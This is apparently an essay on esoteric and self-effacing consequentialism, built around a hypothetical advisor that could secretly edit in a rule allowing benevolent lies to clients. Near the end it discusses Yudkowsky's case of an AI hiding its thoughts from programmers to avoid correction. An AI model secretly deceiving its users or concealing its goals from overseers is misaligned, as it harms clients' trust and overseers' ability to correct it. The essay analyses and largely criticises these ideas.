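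Whether a community should forget consequentialism might depend on whether a few people still remember it. Suppose, using invented figures, that forgetting would bring the community 20 units of benefit a year, but that each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that its new morality will become disastrous, causing a loss of 5,000 units. The expected loss is 50 units a year, so the community should not forget. If a few people remember, and would prevent nine out of ten such disasters, the expected loss falls to 5 units a year, and it becomes worthwhile for everyone else to forget.

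But the precaution has weaknesses. The few must decide when the common morality has become disastrous, and they may be as prone to self-deception as anyone else. Their evidence might destroy the old beliefs without putting anything better in their place, and someone might find the evidence too early. Revealing it would also be so disruptive that the few could hardly use it to make small improvements. The precaution would work best against a large and obvious danger, such as the nuclear war in Parfit's example.

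Parfit also describes Collective Consequentialism, under which each person should believe whichever moral theory would have the best effects if *everyone* believed it. Collective Consequentialism can't be esoteric, so its followers could not leave the evidence with a few people who believed something else.

### Does a theory that nobody believes still matter?

Bernard Williams thought that a wholly self-effacing consequentialism would no longer deserve its name, because it "determines nothing of how thought in the world is conducted". Parfit finds this puzzling, since Williams also says that such a theory requires people's ways of thinking to be for the best, which is a fairly specific and wholly consequentialist requirement.

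Williams added that the theory would cease to have any effect. Parfit replies that its effects would continue. People hold their new beliefs because they once believed consequentialism and did what it required, and those beliefs make the outcome as good as it can be. This is a fair answer as long as circumstances stay the same. But if they change and nobody remembers the reasons for the new morality, people will go on holding beliefs that consequentialism no longer recommends, which makes Williams's charge more plausible.

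Williams also asked whether complete self-effacement would show that a theory was unacceptable, or merely that nobody ought to accept it. Parfit agrees that these are different. People may have moral reasons to stop believing a theory even though it is the one best supported by argument. He imagines a Satan who can't change which moral theory is best but can make belief in that theory have bad effects by the theory's own standard. If utilitarianism is the best theory, Satan ensures that people who believe it make everyone worse off. If the best theory forbids deception, coercion and injustice, he makes its believers more deceitful, coercive and unjust, despite their intentions. In both cases it might be better if nobody believed the best theory, but Satan's interference is no evidence against it.

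Parfit uses this case to answer a harder version of the charge that consequentialism fails in its own terms. In this version, believing consequentialism turns people into pure do-gooders, this makes things worse, and they can change neither their beliefs nor their dispositions. Parfit says this too would be merely a depressing fact about the world. Consequentialism doesn't recommend the disposition, or even belief in itself, and it implies that people should get rid of both if they can.

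The Satan case is convincing if a moral theory can be true in the way a theory about planets can. Parfit acknowledges that philosophers who regard morality as a social product may insist on the publicity condition, and he leaves the matter open.

Adams thinks that even if there are objective moral truths, a moral theory can succeed only if it is suitable for public use and meant for people to encourage, teach to children and practise widely. He argues that calling a kind of conduct morally wrong partly means that people ought in general to discourage it publicly as wrong. A claim in nuclear physics, by contrast, can be true even if it is too dangerous to publish, because it is not about what people should publish. This difference doesn't rule out objective moral truths, since it can be objectively true that people ought to publicly discourage lying.

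This requirement is less strict than it may sound. Adams allows that it might occasionally be right to lie about moral principles. He also thinks it unrealistic to judge a theory by what would happen if everyone followed it perfectly, since teaching a morality to actual people will have quite different results. But he says that someone who affirms a principle of conduct while denying that people should generally teach it is not affirming it as a *moral* principle. A self-effacing consequentialism might therefore not be a theory of right and wrong at all.

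That conclusion depends on what the word "moral" means. A consequentialist could drop the word and say their theory is about what agents have most reason to do. The adviser would then face the same decision about its rule and its beliefs.

### What changes when an agent can edit its rule directly?

Clare's excuse depends on a limit of human nature. Parfit says that it might be better if parents' love would "switch off" whenever other people's lives were also at stake, but that human beings can't fine-tune their motives like this. The adviser, however, could install a rule against lying that switches off in exactly the kinds of case it specifies.

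However, fine-tuning would not remove every case of blameless wrongdoing, because the adviser can write exceptions only for cases it can recognise. If it can't tell which five of its 1,000 consultations are unusual, it may still do best with a simple rule that gives the wrong result in all five, and its excuse would be ignorance. It might also keep the simple rule because clients would trust it less if its rule had exceptions.

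The power to self-edit weakens the argument for self-effacement, which assumes that an agent must stop believing consequentialism to follow certain rules reliably. A person may need to believe that lying is wrong in itself to resist a tempting lie. An adviser that can rewrite its own decision procedure can install the rule "never lie" without that belief, and can also remove the temptation. It would therefore have no need to erase its consequentialism. It would still know why it had adopted the rule and could recognise when that reason no longer held.

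But other people may react to what the adviser believes as well as to what it does. Parfit argues that if lie detectors made everyone transparent, it might be rational for self-interested people to stop believing that self-interest is the only rational aim. Adams notes that even without lie detectors, people who never act against their own interests are unlikely to hide it completely, and may lose a good deal when others stop trusting them. Clients might similarly be wary of an adviser that never lies but openly believes that a sufficiently useful lie would be right. If 100 of its 1,000 clients stayed away for this reason and each lost 3 units of benefit, the total loss would be 300 units, far more than the 25 units that the five useful lies were worth.

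Whether the adviser should then erase the belief depends on what its clients can see. If they can see only what it does and says, erasing the belief might not help much, because they could not tell a real change from a pretence. If they can read its rule and know that the adviser can't rewrite it, they can rely on the rule and have little reason to care what else the adviser believes. Erasing the belief would be most useful if clients can read the adviser's beliefs but know that it can still rewrite its rule. They would have good reason to worry about an adviser that believes in useful lies, since it might later decide that a different rule would do more good.

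## Is it an objection to a moral theory that it must be hidden from some people?

Parfit left open whether a moral theory must satisfy the publicity condition. Eggleston distinguishes three versions. The weakest rules out only self-effacing theories, and a stronger one rules out all esoteric theories. The most demanding, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also requires that people could openly acknowledge their principles to one another. If 100 people all accepted the same theory, but got on well only because each thought the others accepted a different one, their theory could satisfy the two weaker versions but not Rawls's.

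### Is "esoteric morality" a contradiction?

The philosopher Kurt Baier argued that a morality must be public. He held that a code known only to the initiated could at best be a religion, and that "esoteric morality" is a contradiction in terms. If he is right, a consequentialist who recommends secrecy isn't offering a moral theory.

Consequentialists can answer Baier as they could answer Adams, by keeping their theory but no longer calling it "moral". Eggleston endorses a similar reply by Samuel Scheffler.

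Rawls agreed that definitions settle nothing important. He thought publicity was a reasonable requirement, and that we should judge it by the whole theory it belongs to. Scheffler answers that consequentialists can say the requirement doesn't seem reasonable to them. This answer is a little hasty, because Rawls wanted principles that people could use in public to settle their claims against each other, and secret principles would be useless for that. But Rawls extended the condition to all ethical principles, and it is less clear why a person's private decision about whether to lie should have to meet it.

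Another objection is that an esoteric theory recommends beliefs that are false if the theory is true, which looks like bad faith. Eggleston replies that people can have practical reasons to hold a belief that the evidence doesn't support. Parfit also distinguished practical reasons for a belief from evidence for it.

Eggleston uses the same distinction against a dilemma from Bernard Williams. Williams argued that if utilitarianism is true, it is probably better that people don't believe it, and if it is false, it is certainly better that they don't. So either way, it is better that people don't believe it. But "better" means "more useful" in the first case and "more accurate" in the second, so the two cases don't support a single conclusion.

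### Government House

Williams's best-known complaint is about power. His phrase "Government House utilitarianism" refers to the residence of a British colonial governor, and it suggests officials who live by one morality and train their subjects in another.

The main reply is *Secrecy in consequentialism*, by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, which also came out in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013). They defend Sidgwick's conclusions about secrecy, including that consequentialists may have to discourage other people from accepting consequentialism. They also defend an assumption behind these conclusions, that some people know or can learn better than others what is right in certain circumstances.

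They think every coherent consequentialist must accept these claims, except perhaps one who ranks openness above all other values, and they know of nobody who does. They also point out that utilitarians were not the first to see a use for secrecy. One Catholic textbook of medical ethics advised doctors and nurses that, if the truth might alarm a feverish patient, they could tell him his temperature was normal while silently adding "for someone in your condition".

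Some of their examples don't involve an elite ruling over the ignorant. In one, a soldier has deserted, and the fixed penalty is life imprisonment. He begs for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two people know, and the general trusts them. The general destroys the records, moves the soldier behind the lines and orders those who know to keep quiet. The army would fight less well if it learned that fathers could desert without punishment, but nobody learns it, and the children grow up with their father.

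De Lazari-Radek and Singer's hardest case is a surgeon who could secretly kill one patient during a delicate operation and use his organs to save four others. They accept that killing him would be right if the surgeon could count on perfect secrecy. They think it seems unacceptable because it is a rare act that nobody should recommend, even privately. They add that in real life it is probably better to tell doctors never to consider it. This explains why a consequentialist would want people to be horrified by the surgeon, but it doesn't show that the horror is mistaken. Most people who object are thinking of the patient who is killed, and they would still object if they were certain that nobody would find out.

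De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue against definitions like Baier's. An anthropologist may describe morality as a society's shared code, they say, but someone deciding what to do must still ask whether to follow that code. The general has to ask whether a secret pardon would be right, and a definition that excludes his question doesn't help him. They still require him to be consistent, so he must accept that anyone else may do the same in relevantly similar circumstances, including being able to keep the secret.

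T. M. Scanlon's account of morality is more difficult for de Lazari-Radek and Singer. Scanlon thinks right and wrong depend on what we can justify to other people on grounds they could not reasonably reject. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that they justify secrecy to anyone who reads their article. But they admit that Scanlon may want more, since the general can't explain his pardon to the rest of the army without undoing its benefits.

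They also think consequentialists should support openness in most cases. People need a common code so that they can trust one another, and children can hardly learn a secret one. Elites easily persuade themselves that their privileges benefit everybody. Colonial officials could discuss a policy with each other and with London, but not with the people who lived under it, so they got no criticism from those best placed to give it. With this last reason they concede much of Williams's complaint, though as a warning about bad results and not as a separate moral objection.

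### Hooker's reply

Hooker, a rule consequentialist, condemned Sidgwick's proposal as paternalistic duplicity that would be wrong even if it did the most good. He imagines a million people who can understand only very simple rules, and one genius who could do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker thinks the genius should follow the same rules as everyone else, unless this would lead to disaster.

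De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to show that this exception reintroduces secrecy. Suppose the country can survive an invasion only if its soldiers never leave their posts without orders, and that the simple soldiers would run at the first sign of danger if allowed any discretion. The genius correctly judges that defending his own post is futile and escapes. A television reporter asks him why he left. If he explains that the rule has exceptions, the other soldiers will start making exceptions too, and the country will fall. To prevent a disaster he has to make up a different reason, so Hooker's own theory requires him to deceive people about morality.

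In *Publicity in morality* (2010), a response to their article, Hooker holds that moral rules must be suitable to be widely known, taught to children and used to justify oneself to others. He points out that consequentialists who drop this requirement must accept that people ought sometimes to blame someone for doing the most good, as Sidgwick saw, and even to punish them. He also notes that his opponents concede a lot, since they too want openness in most circumstances.

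Hooker has since pressed this point further. If consequentialists agree that people should decide by certain public rules, and that nobody should blame them for doing so, why not let the same rules determine which acts are wrong? De Lazari-Radek and Singer discuss a man whose teachers told him never to lie, because they thought he would misjudge the exceptions, and who therefore tells the truth even when a lie would save an innocent person's life. They suggest that we might judge him by the rules suited to him, or by whether he did what seemed best to him, and that whether to blame him depends on the results of blaming him. Hooker's approach gives a simpler answer if the public rules forbid the lie, but they may not, since Hooker's own rules make an exception for disasters. The two sides also seem to want the word "ethics" to mean different things. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*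 (Singer and de Lazari-Radek 2016), a later reply to Hooker and other critics, discusses wide and narrow definitions of the word.

### Could any theory pass the test?

Eggleston offers two refutations of the weakest version of the publicity condition. The first is that the condition begs the question. People can't usually stop believing a theory at will, so a theory that requires them not to believe it actually requires certain acts, such as founding a school that teaches something else. The condition therefore restricts which acts a moral theory may require, even though moral theories disagree about exactly that question of which acts are required. Peter Railton made the same complaint. For a consequentialist, adopting or spreading a moral theory is an act like any other, and the condition exempts it from assessment by its results without justification.

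Eggleston still allows that a moral objection to secrecy can count against consequentialism, provided it comes with at least a sketch of the rival theory that supports it.

The second refutation is that almost every theory fails the test. Eggleston defines a disaster as an outcome much worse than every alternative, so even common-sense morality probably requires people to prevent one when they can do so without great sacrifice. Take any theory with this requirement, and suppose a blackmailer will destroy a city unless an official puts a drug in the water supply that will make everyone give up the theory. The theory requires the official to use the drug, even though nobody will believe the theory afterward.

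Strict moral theories face this objection too. Suppose a woman must either tell a lie or do something that will cause all rational beings to abandon Kant's moral theory. If that theory forbids the lie, it requires her to cause its abandonment. According to Eggleston, the only theories that avoid the objection are those that forbid causing their own disappearance and rank this duty above all others, including the duty not to kill innocent people. He thinks no reasonable theory does that.

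Some Kantians would reply that deceiving people about morality is uniquely bad because it interferes with their capacity to work out for themselves how to live. These Kantians may know what an absolute ban on such deception would sacrifice, and accept it. Eggleston admits that he has no argument to persuade them. His argument is for the many people who find publicity appealing but haven't noticed how much it could require them to sacrifice.

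Eggleston's examples only need to be possible, and he accepts that they are unlikely ever to happen. The second refutation therefore works against the condition as an absolute requirement, but not against the more modest concern about how much secrecy a theory needs in practice. David Brink, whom Eggleston quotes, thinks a theory is less plausible if it violates publicity in the actual world, but not if it does so only in imaginary cases. Eggleston grants that practical versions of the condition might be useful for comparing theories. The objection is much weaker against a theory that needs secrecy only when there is a blackmailer at the waterworks than against one that regularly needs it in hospitals.

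### The people who bear the burdens

Cholbi accepts that most objections to esoteric morality fail, including the appeal to definitions. He also considers whether secrecy is unfair to people who might be blamed for breaking a rule they never heard of, and replies that a consequentialist need not blame them. He then offers an argument based on evidence, which he hopes a consequentialist can accept.

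Any moral theory assigns people burdens and benefits. To judge whether someone's share is justifiable, we need to know how heavy the burdens are, and the people who bear them usually know this best. Someone who has never had a child, or never watched a friend die in combat, can't fully learn from others what that is like. We should trust people's testimony about their own burdens unless there is a reason not to, though Cholbi doesn't think it is infallible. Dickens's Scrooge, for example, finds ordinary generosity excessive and doesn't notice what he demands of his clerk. A theorist who never asks for such testimony lacks essential evidence.

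So far this shows only that theorists have to ask people about their lives. They could do that without revealing the theory, for example with a questionnaire. Cholbi tries to close this gap. If people find their burdens unacceptable, the theorists can revise the theory, perhaps by changing its account of what is valuable or by no longer requiring people always to do the most good. Cholbi argues that theorists who consult people about their burdens have no good reason to ignore their views on these other questions, and concludes that the whole theory must be open to everyone's scrutiny.

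This step is weaker than the first. As Cholbi concedes, a patient has special knowledge of her own pain but not of whether equality matters more than total happiness. Her views on equality may well be worth hearing, but the theorists could also learn them without telling her which theory they hold.

Cholbi also tries to answer Eggleston. He imagines a council whose members all believe a theory but decide that some of them should stop using it to deliberate, to avert a disaster. He compares this to a constitution that lets a chief executive suspend some of its provisions in a crisis. The theory is merely indirect, because the members still believe it.

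But this is an easier case than Eggleston's, in which the drugged water makes everyone in the city stop believing the theory, not just stop reasoning with it.

Cholbi could give a better answer, because his requirement concerns how people justify a theory, not what the theory may later require of them. The citizens could have examined the theory together, accepted its burdens, agreed to give it up in an emergency, and then drunk the drugged water. This would escape Eggleston's objection, but it would also permit some of the secrecy that Cholbi wants to rule out. A generation that had openly accepted consequentialism could hide it from its grandchildren. If Cholbi replies that the grandchildren must be able to examine it too, Eggleston's objection returns, because the drug might prevent that. Cholbi's argument seems to work better as a reason for distrust, because people who hide a theory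 from those who bear its burdens lose evidence about whether those burdens are fair.

### What should Singer tell people to give?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's first example of justified secrecy concerns aid to people in extreme poverty, the subject of Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries should give far more. They suppose that well-off people ought to give away everything they can spare, but that few would respond to an appeal for so much, and some might become cynical about ethics. Asking for 10 per cent of income might raise more money. Suppose 1,000 people each earn $50,000. If 300 of them would give 10 per cent when asked, that appeal raises $1.5 million. If only 20 would respond to the more demanding appeal, giving $20,000 each, it raises $400,000. A consequentialist should then publicly recommend 10 per cent, personally give more, and tell a friend who could meet the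 higher standard that it is the correct one.

The economist Bryan Caplan debated Singer and noticed that Singer recommended giving roughly 10 per cent, without explaining why he no longer pressed his older, stricter view. Caplan suspected a "noble lie", Plato's term for a myth that rulers tell for the good of the city. After a reader pointed him to the article on secrecy, Caplan concluded that Singer was almost certainly feigning moderation.

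The podcaster Joe Walker later asked Singer whether the 10 per cent figure was an example of esoteric morality. Singer said it was, provided the lower standard raises more money than a higher one would. The figure is easy to remember and resembles a religious tithe. But he added that he would tell anyone who asked why they shouldn't give 20 or 40 per cent that the guideline was for general use and that they should give more if they were willing. He also said he had not endorsed 10 per cent for some years. One of his books has a sliding scale that rises to a third of income, and he thinks the very rich should give more than that. He said he was relying on Walker not to open the programme with this exchange.

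Caplan was therefore right that Singer asks the public for less than he thinks they should give. But "lie" seems too strong, because "Give 10 per cent" is a recommendation and doesn't imply that nobody ought to do more. Some people will wrongly conclude that 10 per cent is all they owe, and if Singer intends them to think so, he is deceiving them. But he gives the real answer to anyone who asks, and his reasoning is in his article.

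Voiron and Puumala, in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism* (2025), propose secrecy that would make people do more than they have to. The problem they address is that one person's emissions may make no expected difference to the harm from climate change. If so, a consequentialist has no climate-related reason to tell anyone not to go for a pleasant Sunday drive, even though the drives do great harm together. Voiron and Puumala are concerned that many people believe single emissions are harmless, and that many others think the difference is too small to be worth a sacrifice. They don't take a position on whether single emissions are in fact harmless.

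Voiron and Puumala suggest that consequentialists could promote "faux principles", such as the idea that living modestly is good in itself, even though a consequentialist would value living modestly only for its effects. Consequentialists could also exaggerate genuine consequentialist principles, or not criticise other people's mistaken arguments for cutting emissions. Voiron and Puumala insist that nobody should deceive the public about facts, and that researchers should not use these methods in their work, because both would damage trust in science.

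The distinction between principles and facts is hard to maintain. One of their examples of exaggeration is telling the public that an average American's emissions cause the death or great suffering of two future people, without explaining that this figure is one person's share of a harm many people cause together. That sounds like a factual claim, and a listener would have good reason to feel misled about the facts.

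One reply to the publicity objection compares using faux principles to running an intelligence agency. Citizens can openly debate whether to have an agency, even though its operations are secret. But citizens know the agency exists and can vote for a government that will restrict it. Someone who gives up flying because of a faux principle doesn't know that anybody has used one on him.

Cholbi's argument also has more force in this case than in Singer's. People who hear only the 10 per cent standard carry a lighter burden than Singer thinks they should, while people who hear a faux principle carry a heavier one and can't judge whether it is fair because they don't know the real reason for it. Voiron and Puumala partly answer this objection by targeting only luxuries, and they admit that their proposal involves a certain kind of deception.

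### Does a hidden override wrong the clients?

Eggleston's refutations defend moral theories, but they don't justify the people who hide them. An adviser that installs a hidden override might wrong all 1,000 of its clients, including the 995 to whom it never tells a benevolent lie, even if its consequentialism is true.

Singer gives the full answer to people who ask for it, but the adviser can't do this without making its override useless. It therefore has to work hardest to mislead the clients who most want to know the truth about it.

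One account of the wrong is itself consequentialist. De Lazari-Radek and Singer observe that some utilitarians count the satisfaction of people's preferences as good, even when those people never learn of it. On this view, if we want our friends' honest opinion of our work and they flatter us, our lives go worse even though we never find out. Most clients presumably want an adviser that is as honest as it appears. If frustrating this wish makes each client's life worse by 0.03 units, the override does 30 units of harm across 1,000 clients, which is more than the 25 units of good that its five useful lies do. Sidgwick would not have counted this harm, because he thought only states of consciousness had ultimate value.

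Philip Pettit's republican view, which Eggleston discusses, offers another account. It holds that people are unfree whenever someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person is a kindly master who never uses it. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces the person who has it to respect the interests of those it affects. The adviser may care a great deal about its clients, but they can't force it to respect their interests, because they can't object to an override they don't know about. It could edit itself so that it could lie only for a client's benefit, but it could later remove that restriction without telling the client.

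Eggleston replies to republicans that secrecy might sometimes serve people's common interests, and that Pettit would accept some domination if it reduced domination overall. Neither point does much to justify the adviser's lies. They may serve its clients' interests, but nothing outside the adviser ensures this, and lying to a man about his brother does not reduce anyone's domination.

The clients also lose any say in whether the adviser may deceive them. When they first arrive, the adviser could ask them how badly they would take a death in the family, without explaining why, and use their answers to estimate how much harm the truth would do. But it could not safely ask the man in hospital whether he would accept being lied to in such a case, and he might have said no. If the clients never complain about the override, the adviser can't treat their silence as consent, since they are silent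 only because of what it told them.

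## Can the agent trust its own judgement that a lie is for the best?

The argument from error applies even if consequentialism is true, because an agent has to recognise when a lie would do the most good. If such occasions are rare and the agent sometimes misjudges, most of the lies that seem right to it may be mistakes. Its conclusion that it should lie may then be better evidence that it has reasoned badly than that the lie would do the most good.

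### Making an exception of one's own case

In *On Utilitarianism*, Mill considers the complaint that a utilitarian will treat his own case as an exception to moral rules and, when tempted, see more utility in breaking a rule than in keeping it. Mill replies that every moral system allows some exceptions, and that people deceive themselves about them whichever system they follow. He is strict about truthfulness, because even a lie that gets someone out of a momentary embarrassment weakens people's reliance on each other's word. But he would allow a lie to keep bad news from someone dangerously ill if only a denial would work, which seems to cover the man in hospital.

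G. E. Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, is stricter. He accepts that breaking a generally useful rule must sometimes be best, but denies that anyone can be justified in thinking that their own case is an exception. If keeping the rule is best in a large majority of cases, it is probably best in this one, and we know too little about the effects of particular acts to conclude otherwise. We also tend to ask the question only when we want something that we could get by breaking the rule, which biases our answer. Since "we can never know which those cases are", Moore concludes that we should never break a rule that is both generally useful and generally practised.

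The agent could sometimes be right to trust its judgement that a lie is for the best. Good lies are rare, so the agent should start with a low probability that this lie is one of them, but strong enough evidence about the particular case could raise it. The rarer good lies are, the stronger that evidence must be.

### How many of the adviser's lies would be mistakes?

Suppose a lie is best in 10 of the adviser's 1,000 consultations, twice as many as in the earlier examples. The adviser spots 9 of those 10, but it also wrongly concludes that it should lie in 5% of the other 990, or about 50 cases. It would then tell about 59 lies, and 9 of them would be for the best. So when the adviser concludes that it should lie, it has only about a 15% chance of being right, even though it is right in 95% of the cases where honesty is best.

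Now suppose a good lie gains 10 units and a bad one costs 4, leaving aside any loss of trust if clients find out. The good lies gain 9 × 10 = 90 units and the bad ones cost 49.5 × 4 = 198, so the policy loses 108 units compared with never lying. The result changes a great deal with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of the 990 ordinary cases in which the adviser wrongly decides to lie:

| False-alarm rate | Mistaken lies | Share of lies that are right | Net result |
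|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50 | 15% | −108 |
| 2.3% | about 23 | 28% | about 0 |
| 1% | about 10 | 48% | +50 |
| 0.5% | about 5 | 65% | +70 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, slightly more than half of the lies are mistakes, but the policy is still beneficial overall because a good lie helps more than a bad one harms. To decide whether to lie, an agent therefore needs to know how bad its mistakes would be as well as how likely they are. If a bad lie did 40 units of harm instead of 4, the adviser's lies would do more good than harm only if the false-alarm rate were below about 0.23%.

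### Ethical injunctions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, has used the argument from error to defend rules without exceptions. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he defines an ethical injunction as a rule that an agent should follow without exception because it is more likely to break the rule mistakenly than correctly. The adviser with a 1% false-alarm rate meets this definition, but it would lose 50 units by following an injunction against lying. Yudkowsky also argues, more convincingly, that mistaken violations may do far more harm than correct ones do good.

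Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ethical Injunctions*, gives two reasons for such rules. The first is that humans run on "corrupted hardware", which he explains in a companion essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. Evolution may have shaped people to believe sincerely that they would use power better than the present rulers, and then to use it for themselves once they have it. If so, seizing power would seem altruistic to them whether or not it was, so the impression is very weak evidence. Yudkowsky proposes a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". He avoids the wording "even when it seems" because people would reply that in their case it doesn't merely seem so.

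Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose programmers are still building its goals and have mistakenly left it wanting to fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. The AI realises that its programmers would correct this if they knew, so it decides to hide its thoughts from them. They would see that decision as strong evidence of a mistake in its goals. Yudkowsky therefore suggests a rule that the AI should shut itself down if it ever decides that fooling its programmers is the right thing to do.

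The shutdown has to be automatic. If the AI first considered whether shutting down would be for the best, it would judge by its faulty goals and probably carry on. But an earlier version, whose goals were still sound, could foresee this and would have reason to keep the rule in later versions. Yudkowsky says he had not worked out the mathematics of such a design, and that it was "only a dream".

The argument is more convincing about lying to programmers than about lying to clients. An AI with the right goals would hardly ever need to deceive the people building it, and a mistake could be catastrophic. But even if nothing is wrong with the adviser's goals, ten in every 1,000 of its clients would be better off with a lie. Its decision to lie to a client is therefore a weaker warning that its goals may be wrong, though it is still a warning.

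### Rare disasters and the ferry *Hydro*

Yudkowsky's other reason for injunctions is that some kinds of act are "black swan bets", which usually succeed but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the agent had not considered. People who get away with one or two such bets tend to make more.

The adviser might not be able to detect the danger from its records. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it tells about 14 lies and gains 70 units per 1,000 consultations. Suppose that one lie in 300 also leads to a disaster of a kind the adviser has never imagined, which does 2,000 units of harm. The disasters do an average of 93 units of harm per 1,000 consultations, so the policy has a net loss of 23. But the adviser would handle an average of more than 21,000 consultations before the first disaster, and until then it would seem to be doing well.

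Truthful answers can lead to unexpected disasters too, so the risk of disaster counts against lying only if lies lead to more of them. Yudkowsky thinks they do, because a liar has to protect each lie from every fact that might expose it, which can require more lies, whereas honest dealings are often simpler. That seems right as a general tendency, but the adviser can't work out from it how much extra risk to allow for.

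Yudkowsky accepts that an injunction may have exceptions. One injunction he gives is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a case where it is right. He then describes a possible exception. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a Norwegian ferry, the *Hydro*, to sink it with a shipment of heavy water that Germany needed for its nuclear research. When a watchman discovered them, Haukelid said they were escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman agreed to overlook their presence. Haukelid considered warning him but decided this might endanger the mission, so he thanked him and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank, and 29 survived.

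Yudkowsky says he "can't say a word against it", although he also thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway. In hindsight, the saboteurs may have killed 18 people for very little, but they had to act on what they knew. If sinking the ferry reduced the chance of a bomb that would kill 100,000 people by even 1 in 1,000, it saved 100 lives in expectation. An injunction is meant to prevent this kind of calculation, and here the calculation may have been correct. Stakes like these are much harder to find in the adviser's consultations.

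### Deceiving oneself

Yudkowsky is more confident about an injunction against self-deception. He thinks anyone with a clever reason to believe something other than the probable truth has more likely made a mistake than found a belief that will benefit them in the long run. He accepts that many people have been better off with a false belief, but replies that every lottery also has a winning ticket, and the difficulty is knowing beforehand which one it is.

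He considers self-deception riskier than lying, because liars still know the truth and can watch for trouble. A person who believes that prayer will cure a lump may not see a doctor, and has no way of noticing the danger. Someone hiding Jews from the Gestapo might imagine as vividly as possible that nobody is in the basement, but they do this only to convince the officer and still know the truth themselves.

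Yudkowsky doesn't know of anyone who has knowingly faced an exception to this rule. That is fairly weak evidence, because people who succeed in deceiving themselves can't report it. His point about noticing danger is stronger. It applies to the adviser that erased its consequentialism and so could not see when its rule had stopped serving its clients.

### The lie that looks best

An agent can overrate its lies even without the bias that corrupted hardware involves. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and an option is more likely to be picked if its estimate is too high.

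*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which every option is really worth 0, and the errors in the estimates average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average with three options, and about 2 with 30. Suppose an adviser's errors have a standard deviation of 5 units, and every lie it could tell a client would do exactly as much good as the truth. On average, the best of three lies will seem about 4 units better than the truth, and the best of 30 will seem about 10 units better. An adviser that thinks of more lies is therefore more likely to conclude wrongly that it should tell one, unless its estimates also become more accurate.

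The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that overestimating an option doesn't necessarily make it the wrong choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is usually still the best. But the curse can affect the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, which is accurate to within a coin. The labels on the other nine may be off by up to 19 coins, and the highest is 60. All nine actually contain 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box labelled 60 gets 45 coins instead of about 50.

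Telling the truth is probably more like the box marked 50, because the adviser has given hundreds of truthful answers and seen what follows. The value of a lie to the man in hospital depends on who else visits him, what they tell him and how he would react, so the adviser's estimate of it is much less certain.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand about options of that kind. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the corrected value is

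corrected value = m + w(V − m), where w = t² / (t² + s²).

Here V is the estimate, m is the average value of such options, t is the standard deviation of their true values, and s is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose lies of this kind are worth −4 units on average compared with the truth (m = −4), with t = 3. The adviser estimates that one such lie is worth +10 (V = 10). If s = 5, then w is about 0.26 and the corrected value is about −0.3, so the adviser should tell the truth. If s = 2, then w is about 0.69 and the corrected value is about +5.7, so it should lie.

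### Does cluelessness favour honesty?

All these figures leave out consequences nobody can foresee. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, notes that either telling a white lie or not telling it might eventually cause a hurricane. A conversation that runs a few seconds longer also makes people late, which affects when couples conceive and therefore which children they have. Everything those children do is then a consequence of the conversation. We can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out, because the total of many independent random steps tends to move further from zero as steps are added. James Lenman had argued that consequentialists are therefore almost entirely clueless about the results of what they do.

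The remote effects of telling the truth are as hard to estimate as those of a lie, so an agent that can't estimate the effects of a lie can't assume that telling the truth is safer. Moore argues on the assumption that people know which rules are generally useful. Elsewhere he suggested that an act's effects probably become too slight to matter after a time, but Greaves finds this implausible.

Greaves answers Lenman by appealing to expected value. For every story in which the lie leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which telling the truth does. The adviser should consider the two equally likely, so they cancel out when it compares the expected values of its options. It can therefore keep using its estimates of foreseeable effects, but the argument gives it no extra reason to lie or to tell the truth.

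Greaves thinks some cases are harder, when there are reasons to expect one option to have much better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. A general policy of benevolent lying could be one of them. Mill thought that anything that weakens trust holds back civilisation, but Sidgwick thought some loss of trust was desirable. People who trust their advisers completely may also stop thinking for themselves.

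In such cases, Greaves suggests, an agent might need to use a set of probability assignments instead of just one. Suppose that on some of the adviser's assignments a policy of lying is 50 units better than never lying, and on others it is 200 units worse. She discusses a liberal criterion, which permits an option unless some alternative is better on *every* assignment, and so permits both policies. A restrictive criterion permits an option only if no alternative is better on *any* assignment. It permits neither policy, so honesty has no advantage on either criterion.

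*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) contends that Greaves's distinction between easy and hard cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, it is also a problem for any consequentialist case for honesty. Thorstad and Mogensen argue in *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020) that clueless agents can often rationally rely on simple decision procedures. "Never lie" might be one, since people have long experience of how honesty turns out. But that experience concerns effects people could observe, and the adviser should have counted those already.

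### Can the agent correct for its own errors?

The main objection to injunctions, which Yudkowsky raises himself, is that an agent that knows about these sources of error can redo its calculation to allow for them. The adviser with a 5% false-alarm rate can work out that the lies it feels inclined to tell would make things worse by about 1.8 units on average. It will then stop telling them without an injunction. It can still lie when its evidence is much better than usual, which an injunction would forbid.

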